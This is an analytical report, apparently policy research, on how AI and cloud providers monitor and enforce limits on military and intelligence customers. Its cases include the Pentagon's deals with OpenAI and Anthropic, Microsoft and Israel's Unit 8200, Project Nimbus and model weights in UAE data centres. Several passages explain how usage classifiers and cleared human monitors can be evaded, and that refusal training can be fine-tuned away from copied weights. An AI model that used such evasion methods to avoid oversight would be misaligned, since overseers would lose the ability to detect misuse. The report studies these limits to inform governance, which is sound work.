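The restriction on weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon can change some of those rules. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract will keep applying current law and policy even if they later change. The contract excerpts support this most clearly for the directive's testing rules, because they cite the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. They give no date for the policy that determines when human control is required, so if a future secretary relaxed that policy, government lawyers could argue that the contractual limit had relaxed with it. The full contract may contain wording that prevents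 this.

OpenAI also argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the device. The restriction is an obstacle for a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection, but much less so for one with a reliable data link, which could receive instructions from a model in a distant data centre. A cloud model could also choose targets for many weapons at once without controlling any of them directly.

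The March additions strengthened the limits on surveillance. The February wording prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only as consistent with existing legal authorities. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban expressly includes surveillance using data the government buys, which partly answers Amodei's objection that existing law leaves a gap. It does not cover surveillance of foreigners, and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave out Americans whose messages an agency collects while targeting someone abroad.

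The new wording also begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that the clause prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI could reply that the explicit mention of purchased data would then have little purpose, since buying such data is often legal. OpenAI has the better argument, but a company without access to the classified records might never learn that the two sides disagreed.

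According to a report in The Information that the government filed in the lawsuit, Amodei wrote to Anthropic's employees that the safety layer in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He was describing a competitor, hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with his own company. OpenAI's excerpts do not settle whether he was right, because they do not cover who can read flagged prompts, who decides whether a limit has been crossed, or whether OpenAI may suspend one user while the model stays available to others. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke it, but ending a whole deployment would be a drastic response to one suspicious project, especially since the D.C. Circuit has treated a supplier's refusal as a possible security risk.

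OpenAI says it is better able to check that its limits are followed than Anthropic was. But Anthropic's two bans applied even to lawful uses, whereas OpenAI's limits depend largely on existing law and policy.

### Whether a supplier should restrict military use

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate the Pentagon and cut its budget, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. The D.C. Circuit's majority made this argument in constitutional terms when it held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) made a more practical objection to Lin's judgment in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about a system a mission depends on. At the May hearing,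 the government's lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

These are strong arguments against letting a supplier interrupt an operation, but Anthropic had no technical means to do that. They are weaker against a supplier that states its terms before the sale. The Pentagon could have bought a model from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose leaves the government free to pursue that purpose by other means. The refusal would come closer to a veto if only one company made a good enough model, or if every suitable supplier insisted on the same limits.

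Democratic control also depends on Congress and the courts knowing what the executive is doing. If officials decide in secret that a new form of surveillance is lawful, voters cannot object to it, and a supplier may be one of the few outsiders who could notice. This is a good reason for outside scrutiny, though not necessarily by the company that sells the model, which has commercial interests and may give way when a large contract is at stake. Congress could instead prohibit particular uses and require the Pentagon to keep records that prove compliance.

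Anthropic could not see the prompts or the risk scores, so its ban on mass surveillance depended on the Pentagon's honesty and gave little protection against an official willing to break it. If the Pentagon had violated the ban, Anthropic would have needed a leak or a newspaper report to find out, and would have had trouble proving a breach in court without classified evidence.

The ban still had some value. Most officials follow contracts, and government lawyers may refuse to approve a project that plainly violates one. A written limit also gives an employee with doubts something specific to cite. The Pentagon evidently thought the terms mattered, since it spent months trying to remove them. A ban of this kind works best on people who want to comply, so it is most useful for preventing careless or disputed uses and least useful against deliberate abuse.

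### Cleared staff as monitors

Employees with security clearances could in principle allow a provider to check compliance with its contractual limits. They can work inside the classified network, read material that other staff cannot, test whether the classifiers are working, and update the classifiers when users find a way around them. Claude Gov had no comparable arrangement for enforcing its usage policy.

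The workload could be manageable. If, as a hypothetical example, military users send a million prompts a day and the classifiers flag one in a thousand, reviewers have 1,000 exchanges to read. At five minutes each, that takes about 83 hours, or a full day for ten or eleven people. Judging an exchange from its text alone is harder. A prompt that asks the model to match phone records with home addresses doesn't show whether the people are Americans, how the agency got the records or whether a court approved the search. The reviewer would have to ask the agency and would usually have no way to check its answer.

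Secrecy rules also divide information among cleared people, so a reviewer with access to one programme may have no right to see another, even at the same level of classification. An agency could use one programme to collect data on Americans and another to analyse it, and each reviewer would see only part of the work. This resembles the attacker who spreads requests across three regions, but here the customer controls both the boundaries and the monitors' access. The government can also withdraw a reviewer's clearance, and American courts rarely question such decisions.

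A reviewer who finds a violation can't share the details with executives who lack clearances, so the provider needs at least one cleared person with the authority to act. The reviewer can't tell the public either, but can go to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, or to the intelligence committees in Congress. OpenAI's announcement describes cleared engineers "helping the government" and cleared researchers in the loop, but doesn't specify whether either group can read prompts, stop a use or report one outside the chain of command. Employees who both support and monitor the customer may also hesitate to accuse people they work with every day.

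Cleared staff are therefore a good safeguard against technical failure and against misuse that the Pentagon would normally want to catch too, such as an analyst looking up a former partner. They are a much weaker safeguard against a programme that senior officials have approved, because those officials control the staff's access and decide what counts as lawful. An inspector general is better placed to judge such a programme, since that office can demand the legal authorisation as well as the prompts, but it can examine only the records that the agency has kept. The risk scores that Anthropic could not see might have been useful to an inspector general, provided the Pentagon preserved them with the prompts.

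## Israeli government cloud contracts and the limits of provider inspection

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov because the model ran on secret networks. Microsoft similarly could not open an Israeli military unit's files on its commercial cloud without breaking its own privacy promises, but it found enough evidence in its business records to cut off some of the unit's services in September 2025. Google and Amazon reportedly accepted an Israeli government contract, known as Project Nimbus, that forbids such cutoffs.

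### Unit 8200's phone recordings

Unit 8200 is an Israeli army surveillance and cyber warfare unit, roughly comparable to the American NSA. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The magazine investigated with The Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call, using 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked Microsoft documents.

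Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. According to the sources, its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to track the whole population and won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a separate area within Azure. The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The documents do not show how much of this data belonged to the unit.

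Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several insisted that the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The army denied working with Microsoft to store or process data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found a few weeks later.

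### What Microsoft could examine

In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that its first investigation had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company had interviewed dozens of employees and studied documents, with help from an outside firm. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

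After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the findings in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The investigators used financial statements, internal documents, emails, messages and other business records. These records supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

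The investigators never opened the ministry's files. They could not listen to a recording to learn who was speaking, or read what the unit had asked an AI service to do. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. He cited no law that prevented the company from looking.

Microsoft has a good commercial reason for that restraint. If it opened one ministry's files because of a newspaper article, a bank or another government would wonder what might lead it to open theirs. But the promise protects the customer's privacy, and in this case the customer was allegedly using the service to invade the privacy of millions of people who had no contract with Microsoft.

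The May review probably missed the problem partly because nobody had told the reviewers where to look. They were responding to general concerns that the Israeli military used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people. The August article named a unit, a type of data and a country, and Microsoft called the new allegations more precise. Microsoft did have information about the storage in the Netherlands, since the journalists' figure for it came from leaked company documents.

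Some employees may also have known more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were able to guess what the audio files were. Microsoft has since promised to review how it oversees employees' security clearances outside the United States. The law may bar a local employee with a clearance from telling headquarters what a military customer has said, though Microsoft has not said this happened.

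Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 (The National, 2026). Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary does not describe the ministry's answer, name the AI services or give the volume of data. In May, EFF and other rights groups had asked Microsoft to publish its findings, shortly before reports that the company had fired the general manager of its Israeli business.

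Microsoft also promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, reviews when circumstances change, and better guidance for staff. It has opened an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. This may prove the most useful measure, because engineers who work with a customer often learn what a project is for. In a shareholder proposal published in July, IPJC (2026), a faith-based campaign group, objected that Microsoft's own human rights checks had failed to detect the misuse that journalists found. The objection is fair, and none of the new measures lets Microsoft see customers' files.

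### What usage records can show

A cloud company keeps metadata, meaning records of how a customer uses a service rather than the material the customer puts into it. It also has its correspondence with the customer.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and subscriptions | Which account bought which services, and when | Which team used them, if several share an account |
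| Storage meters | How much data there is and how fast it grows | Whether the files are phone calls, drone video or backups |
| Server location | Which country's courts can most easily reach the data | Where the customer collected it and whom it concerns |
| AI service usage | The type of service, such as translation, and the number of requests | What the text said and what the customer did with the result |
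| Emails and meeting notes | What the customer told the company about its plans | Whether the customer told the truth |

Storage volume alone gives little indication of what is stored, as the leaked figure shows. The journalists equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, or 57.5 megabytes an hour. The same space could hold almost six million hours of video at two gigabytes an hour, or 3.8 billion photographs of three megabytes each.

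A provider can learn more from how fast the stored data grows. Sources described the project's goal as storing "a million calls an hour". If a call lasts three minutes on average, that is 50,000 hours of audio every hour, which would add about 69 terabytes a day. Few customers steadily add data at that rate, and Microsoft knew that this one was an intelligence unit. That would have been a good reason to ask what the data was, but it would not have proved that the callers were civilians.

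Usage records for AI models have the same weakness. Suppose an account sends ten million short texts to a translation service in one night. The provider can count them, and may see that they were translated from Arabic into Hebrew, but it cannot tell whether they came from tapped phones or public news sites. It also cannot recognise an attacker who keeps rewording a forbidden request, except perhaps by a burst of requests of similar length.

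A provider can infer more from a bill when the customer uses a specialised service. In November 2026, The Guardian reported that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv early in the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The army wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. A bill for Rekognition would show that an account had processed millions of images, and might show that it had compared faces. But the army reportedly used the service to look for both Israeli hostages and suspected militants, and the bill could be the same for either search.

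Amazon responded that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud. That may be true of the photographs themselves. But the army department responsible had told Amazon that it intended to use Rekognition for facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' account of the leak, *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. If so, Amazon knew an important part of the purpose without inspecting any files.

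Business records are therefore a reasonable way to test a specific allegation, but they rarely reveal misuse that nobody has reported. They are most useful when the provider can make the customer explain them. Microsoft could disable the subscriptions and leave the ministry to show that its use was legitimate. A provider that has agreed by contract not to suspend service has much less leverage.

### The Nimbus terms

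Google and Amazon won the Project Nimbus contract in 2021. The contract is worth $1.2 billion and runs for an initial seven years. The companies provide cloud computing and AI services to Israeli ministries, security services and military units, and have also built data centres in Israel.

Most of what is publicly known about the disputed terms comes from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents that The Guardian obtained, including a final version of the contract. +972 Magazine described them in October 2025. According to the documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if the use violates their terms of service or they later change their policies. If they restricted it, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

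According to a finance ministry analysis, Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This resembles the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, but the Nimbus terms reportedly also bar the supplier from withdrawing. The companies agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract, according to a government memo.

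The ban on withdrawal has a source besides the leak. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, describes a ban on shutting down services or denying them to particular government bodies, and links to a Times of Israel article about the signing of the deal. The rule that the ban applies even when Israel breaks the companies' terms of service comes from the leaked documents.

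Google declined to say which Israeli demands it had accepted. It has repeatedly said that the ministries using its cloud agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But The Intercept had earlier reported that an "adjusted" set of policies governs Nimbus, and quoted a Google lawyer's warning that the company would have to accept a non-negotiable contract favourable to the government. Breese reports that Google also says its work is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military workloads. That phrase describes what Google intends the contract for, and Israel could use the cloud for other purposes while complying with every term.

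Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent. Israel's finance ministry called the contracts confidential and said that both companies had accepted "stringent contractual obligations" to protect Israel's vital interests. None of these replies specifically denies the ban on suspension.

### Why Israel wanted them

Israeli officials feared that foreign courts, or the companies themselves, might cut off the service. In a 2022 opinion, the justice ministry noted that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. It warned that such laws could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. It also worried that a court might order a cloud company to hand over Israeli data. Officials expected employees, shareholders and campaign groups to put pressure on the companies.

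The Microsoft case showed that the fear of suspension was realistic. Nimbus serves civilian agencies as well as the army, so a general shutdown could interrupt tax collection or benefit payments because of an intelligence unit's actions. Any government that moves its records to a foreign company's servers takes a similar risk. In November 2026, Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned about dependence on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres.

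These reasons justify protection against sudden loss of service. A contract could provide it by requiring several months' notice, guaranteeing time to move data elsewhere, and limiting any suspension to the unit that broke the rules. Microsoft limited its action to the unit involved. A ban on any enforcement of the terms goes much further because it also protects a unit that deliberately breaks them.

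The ministry apparently kept the recordings. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move them from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's, and Microsoft's summary mentions public reports of a planned transfer to a competitor. If the move took place, the surveillance probably continued after the suspension without Microsoft's involvement.

### A contract in place of a law

A contract can forbid a cloud company from inspecting government data or cutting off government customers without making those terms public, and it can bind the company wherever it operates because the company has consented. Israel could have imposed the same duties by law, but parliament would have had to debate the law, foreign governments could have objected, and a company with no staff or servers in Israel might have ignored it.

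The two episodes differ in how much control the provider gave up. Microsoft's standard customer commitments kept it from looking at the ministry's files, much as a secrecy law would have, but it could still stop serving the ministry. The Nimbus terms, if the documents are accurate, rule that out too. Amazon says it cannot see its customers' workloads, so under those terms it could neither find misuse in their files nor act on misuse that a journalist found.

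A provider can refuse a contract that denies it the right to suspend service, but it may then lose the sale to a competitor that accepts. Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract over Microsoft, reportedly in part because they accepted Israel's conditions.

A contract also cannot override another country's law. If a Dutch court with jurisdiction over Amazon ordered it to stop processing certain Israeli data, the contract's ban on suspending service would give Amazon no right to continue. Complying would be expensive, because Israel could claim the penalties. A court would have little reason to excuse Amazon from a conflict it had helped to create.

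Since the provider can do so little after signing, it should do most of its checking beforehand. Amazon says it carries out human rights assessments of its business. The Intercept (2025) investigated Amazon's sales to the Israeli arms makers Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, and asked whether Amazon had done such an assessment before selling services to weapons companies. Amazon declined to comment.

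### Payments that would reveal a secret order

Under a second unusual term in the leaked documents, if a foreign authority obtains Israel's data from Google or Amazon and a gag order forbids the company to say so, the company must send Israel a small payment in shekels. The amount is the foreign country's telephone code followed by enough zeros to make four digits. A disclosure in the United States (+1) would produce a payment of 1,000 shekels. Android Authority explains that a disclosure in Denmark (+45) would produce one of 4,500.

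The company must pay within 24 hours of handing over the data. If it concludes that the gag order forbids even a hint about the country, it must pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000. The contract reportedly calls these payments "special compensation". Neither company answered when journalists asked whether it had ever made such a payment.

Google called it "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no "processes in place to circumvent our confidentiality obligations". Amazon's statement could be true even if the clause exists, because a company can sign a clause without setting up a way to carry it out. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless. But in the leaked documents, its officials acknowledged that the demand "might collide" with American law, and that the companies might then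 have to violate either the contract or their legal obligations.

Suppose an American judge orders Amazon to produce an Israeli ministry's records and to tell nobody for a year. Amazon hands them over and the next day pays Israel 1,000 shekels, an amount that both sides have agreed in writing signals a disclosure to the United States. Some lawyers told The Guardian that the code was a clever way to obey the letter of a gag order while defeating its purpose. But it seems to violate the letter too, because a ban on notifying the customer covers notice in any form. The payment of 100,000 shekels would hide the country but still reveal that a secret disclosure had taken place.

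Amazon would risk being held in contempt of court, and employees who meant to help a suspect could face charges of obstructing justice. The contract would be a poor defence. American judges can give weight to a foreign law that conflicts with their orders, but Amazon's duty to warn Israel would come from a deal it chose to sign.

The code is also unnecessary when secrecy is not legally binding. According to Rep. Jayapal's office, American agencies routinely demand secrecy when they subpoena companies, although usually only a court can impose it. A company that receives such a demand without a court order can usually tell its customer openly. The payments would therefore be useful mainly when making them is unlawful.

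Some companies publish a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret demands, and stop once they receive one. They can argue that no court should force them to publish a falsehood. That argument does not help a company that makes a payment, because paying actively sends a signal. Under the Nimbus arrangement, if Israel relies on the promised payment and Amazon obeys the gag order by not paying, Israel will wrongly conclude that nobody has taken its data.

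The warning would come too late to stop the disclosure, and it would not identify the investigation or the records. But it could still prompt Israel to move its remaining data out of that country, or officials to destroy other evidence. A judge who knew of the clause could reasonably require the company to confirm that it had made no payment.

A provider can lawfully promise less, as OpenAI does when it promises to tell users once a gag order expires. It can also agree to ask the court for permission to inform the foreign government. A state can protect stored files by keeping the only encryption key itself, but this does not protect prompts while an AI service is answering them.

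## Model weights in Gulf data centres

American AI companies that run their models in Gulf data centres risk a foreign state obtaining the weights, because a data centre needs a copy of a model's weights to run it. Israel had a similar fear about its files on an American company's servers. No state is publicly known to have forced a provider to hand over the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). But in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the national security adviser controls the company that is building the largest AI site, so the state might not need a court order to get access to the machines.

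### Why losing weights is worse than losing logs

A state with a usable copy of a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, where the provider cannot see the requests or close an account. The provider cannot delete the copy, and the state can keep using it after the provider releases a better model. A leaked log can also do lasting harm to the people whose conversations it contains, but it covers a limited period, and the provider can go on monitoring its service afterwards.

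Someone who holds a copy of the weights has no reason to run the provider's classifiers or keep logs for the provider. Some protection would remain, because the model's training to refuse certain requests is part of the weights. But researchers have repeatedly removed such refusals from openly published models with a small amount of further training, and a government with capable engineers could probably do the same.

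Model weights can be copied quickly. Providers rarely publish the size of their largest models, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer it in about 13 minutes. A provider can slow down a remote thief, though not someone who carries out a drive, by limiting outbound bandwidth, since text answers need little of it. At ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days.

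A stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones appear. It could remain dangerous for longer, because an attacker can still use a year-old model for work that its provider would have blocked.

### What American companies run in the UAE

In May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The campus's computing capacity is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

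The first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on behalf of the Emirati president on mohamedbinzayed.ae. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on 8 December that the two buildings for those 200 megawatts were complete. The report does not establish that OpenAI was running models there, because completed buildings may still lack servers.

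Microsoft's facilities in the UAE have been running for longer. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It plans to spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029, including $1.5 billion on a stake in G42.

| | Stargate UAE | Microsoft's data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the site | G42 | Microsoft, with another 200 megawatts planned from Khazna, a G42 subsidiary |
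| Who operates the computers | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft |
| Status | First two buildings complete in December 2026 | Already running AI services in November 2025 |
| Public evidence of frontier weights | None specific to the site | Microsoft uses its chips there to offer OpenAI and Anthropic models |

None of these companies explicitly states in its announcements that frontier weights are in the UAE. Microsoft's description strongly suggests that they are, because a chip must hold at least part of a model's weights in memory to run the model. But the description could also cover applications that run in the UAE and call a model elsewhere. OpenAI's offer of regional processing in the UAE is better evidence, because a model has to be in the country to process prompts there. The weights of some OpenAI models are therefore almost certainly in the UAE, but the public documents don't show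 which models these are or which buildings hold them. The evidence for Anthropic's weights is weaker.

OpenAI may keep its riskiest models out of Gulf data centres. In its security policy for partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI says that some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations. It promises to assess the risk before each deployment and to let nobody access its models without its direct approval. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, found no indication that the Emirati government would get access to a model's internal components or the right to modify it.

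Speed is a weak reason to keep the weights of an ordinary chatbot in the Gulf. The Commerce Department promoted the campus as a way to serve nearly half the world's population quickly. But light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the 23,000-kilometre round trip between Abu Dhabi and Virginia takes roughly 0.12 seconds, and somewhat longer on a real cable route. A user who waits several seconds for an answer will hardly notice the delay. Data-residency rules for local customers, cheap energy and the UAE's wish to have the computers on its own soil are stronger reasons.

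Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reported that the UAE would probably spread the later phases across the country and might put some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the sites protects the service against missiles, but each site that runs a model needs its own copy of the weights. Officials also want air defences, which could bring Emirati forces close to the machines.

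### What American export law requires

Until July 2026, Microsoft needed American licences to ship advanced chips to the UAE. Microsoft describes the licence conditions only in general terms, as strict cybersecurity, national security and technology requirements. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, Microsoft president Brad Smith also mentioned physical security. Conditions like these protect model weights indirectly, because the guards and locks that protect the chips also protect the models running on them.

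Under a rule in force since 10 July, the UAE in general still needs licences for advanced chips, but its government agencies, including the armed forces, do not (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The exempt list also includes G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Anthropic is not on it. Egan, Leiter and colleagues stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) that the exemption applies only if every end user is on the list, and that other restrictions on who may use the chips and for what still apply.

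The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. The department expects both to become "U.S. companies" by then but doesn't explain what that means. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. American ownership could expose G42 to more American legal demands, but the Emirati police could still reach its buildings and most of its local staff.

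The rule weakens the protection of weights in two ways. Washington has lost an easy way to insist on physical security, because it cannot attach new licence conditions to chip shipments that need no licence. Emirati agencies can also now buy advanced chips for themselves and could use them to run a copied model. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 systems has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the one-terabyte model in the earlier example many times over.

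Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States received in return for relaxing its controls. The Trump administration answers that the UAE is a close military partner with effective export controls of its own. The UAE also agreed in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China. That reduces the risk that chips or weights will end up in China, but the UAE may still want the weights for itself.

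The July rule covers chips and does not mention weights. A Biden administration rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

The US government has shown that it can restrict a model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users.

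The department relaxed the order after two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a letter of 26 June let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Four days later the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In August, senators asked the administration what standards it uses for such decisions (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

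An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a provider "exports" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer. The question is difficult when the model stays in Virginia, but copying its weights to Abu Dhabi is much easier to call an export.

If the UAE had demanded Claude's weights from Microsoft while the June order was in force, handing them over without a licence would have broken American law. Microsoft would have faced a true conflict of laws and could have cited it as a reason to refuse. Since 30 June, no licence requirement under the order has applied to those models. The Commerce Department could send another letter if it learned of a demand in time, but a gag order might prevent Microsoft's local staff from reporting it.

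### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement in April 2024, when Microsoft bought its stake in G42. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which consulted the American and Emirati governments on it. It commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI. They must also verify their customers' identities. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft’s plans* describes the agreement in similar terms.

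According to a 2024 Reuters report, Smith said Microsoft could enforce the agreement through arbitration in London and would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Arbitration is useful if G42 is careless with a server room or lets an unapproved customer use the chips. But it takes months or years, and a copied model would be out of Microsoft's control within minutes.

The agreement also binds G42 but not the Emirati state. If a prosecutor ordered G42 to open a server room, the company could obey and pay Microsoft for the breach. The UAE's consultation on the text gives Microsoft a good political argument but doesn't make the agreement a treaty.

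G42's ownership makes the agreement more effective than its legal form suggests. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He would probably know about a plan to seize an American model, and his company would lose American chips, partners and investors if the seizure became public. The risk of losing them is a strong deterrent while the partnership is valuable to the UAE. It would be much weaker in a crisis in which Washington had already cut off the chips, because the UAE would have less to lose and a greater need for a model it could run alone.

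### What a state can order

Servers in Abu Dhabi are subject to Emirati law whoever owns them. Emirati prosecutors can order searches and seize evidence in criminal cases. The constitution protects private property but allows the state to take it for the public benefit, under a law and with fair compensation. Compensation could cover the hardware and perhaps the model's lost value, but it could not make the weights secret again. The free zones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai that attract foreign companies have their own commercial laws, but federal criminal law still applies there.

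The UAE's data protection law does little to protect model weights. It covers people's personal data rather than a company's trade secrets, and it excludes government data and personal data held by security and judicial authorities.

A state can also put pressure on staff. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, including nearly 100 engineers. OpenAI's promise to approve everyone with access to its models would not stop an Emirati official from ordering an approved engineer who lives in Dubai to copy the weights. The provider can reduce this risk by ensuring that nobody in the country can copy weights on their own, so that a local engineer can truthfully say they are unable to carry out the order.

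Several other countries have powers that might reach weights:

- In the United States, Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic concerned its restrictions on use rather than a copy of its weights.
- The European Commission can demand access to evaluate a model, but probably not a copy to keep.
- A British technical capability notice is meant to help carry out warrants for communications and related data, so it would be an awkward tool for obtaining a model.
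- Chinese intelligence officers can inspect or take files in China, which would include weights on a server there.
- A judge in a civil lawsuit could order a company to let the other side's experts examine weights under a protective order, as judges already do with source code.
- Creditors of a bankrupt data-centre operator might claim its servers, though the provider could argue that the models on them were never the operator's property.

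Some governments already have frontier models on their own networks by agreement. The Pentagon, for example, runs Claude Gov on systems that Anthropic cannot reach, so it has no need to compel access. The lack of known seizures elsewhere is somewhat reassuring, but companies have kept frontier weights in the Gulf for only a few years, and a gag order could conceal a demand for them.

### Data embassies

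A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another country's data under the second country's legal protection. Estonia opened the first under a treaty signed with Luxembourg in June 2017. A large cyberattack had disrupted Estonian government and bank websites in 2007, and officials wanted the state to keep working even if it lost control of its territory. Estonia therefore keeps copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre belonging to the Luxembourg government.

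Estonia could not rely on the rules for ordinary embassies alone, because the Vienna Convention of 1961 protects a diplomatic mission's premises and archives, and a rented server room with no diplomats in it does not clearly count as a mission. The 2017 treaty with Luxembourg therefore protects the server room explicitly. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, though they can presume it in an emergency such as a fire. Luxembourg's courts and police may not search, requisition or seize the equipment.

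Saudi Arabia wants to offer AI companies something similar. In April 2025, its communications regulator published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law, which sets out three types of data centre.

| Type | Who uses it | Which foreign law applies | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own purposes | That government's law | An agreement between the two states |
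| Extended hub | A private operator and its customers | The law of the foreign state that backs the hub | An agreement between the states and another with the operator |
| Virtual hub | Customers of a service provider in Saudi Arabia | The law of a designated foreign state, for the customers' content | Saudi approval of the provider and designation of the foreign state |

Saudi Arabia's law was still a draft at the end of 2025. It gives a provider no immunity until the country has enacted it and signed the necessary agreements. Bahrain adopted a law in 2018 that resembles the draft's virtual hub provisions. Under the Bahraini law, foreign customers' cloud data can remain subject to their home country's law.

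Estonia's treaty would not protect OpenAI's weights, because it covers the data and equipment of the Estonian state. A private hub could protect a model that the American government ran for itself, but not one that a company sold to Saudi businesses. The extended hub would suit a commercial provider better, because it would apply the foreign state's law to a site run by a private operator. The United States would have to agree to back the hub, and might demand security conditions in return.

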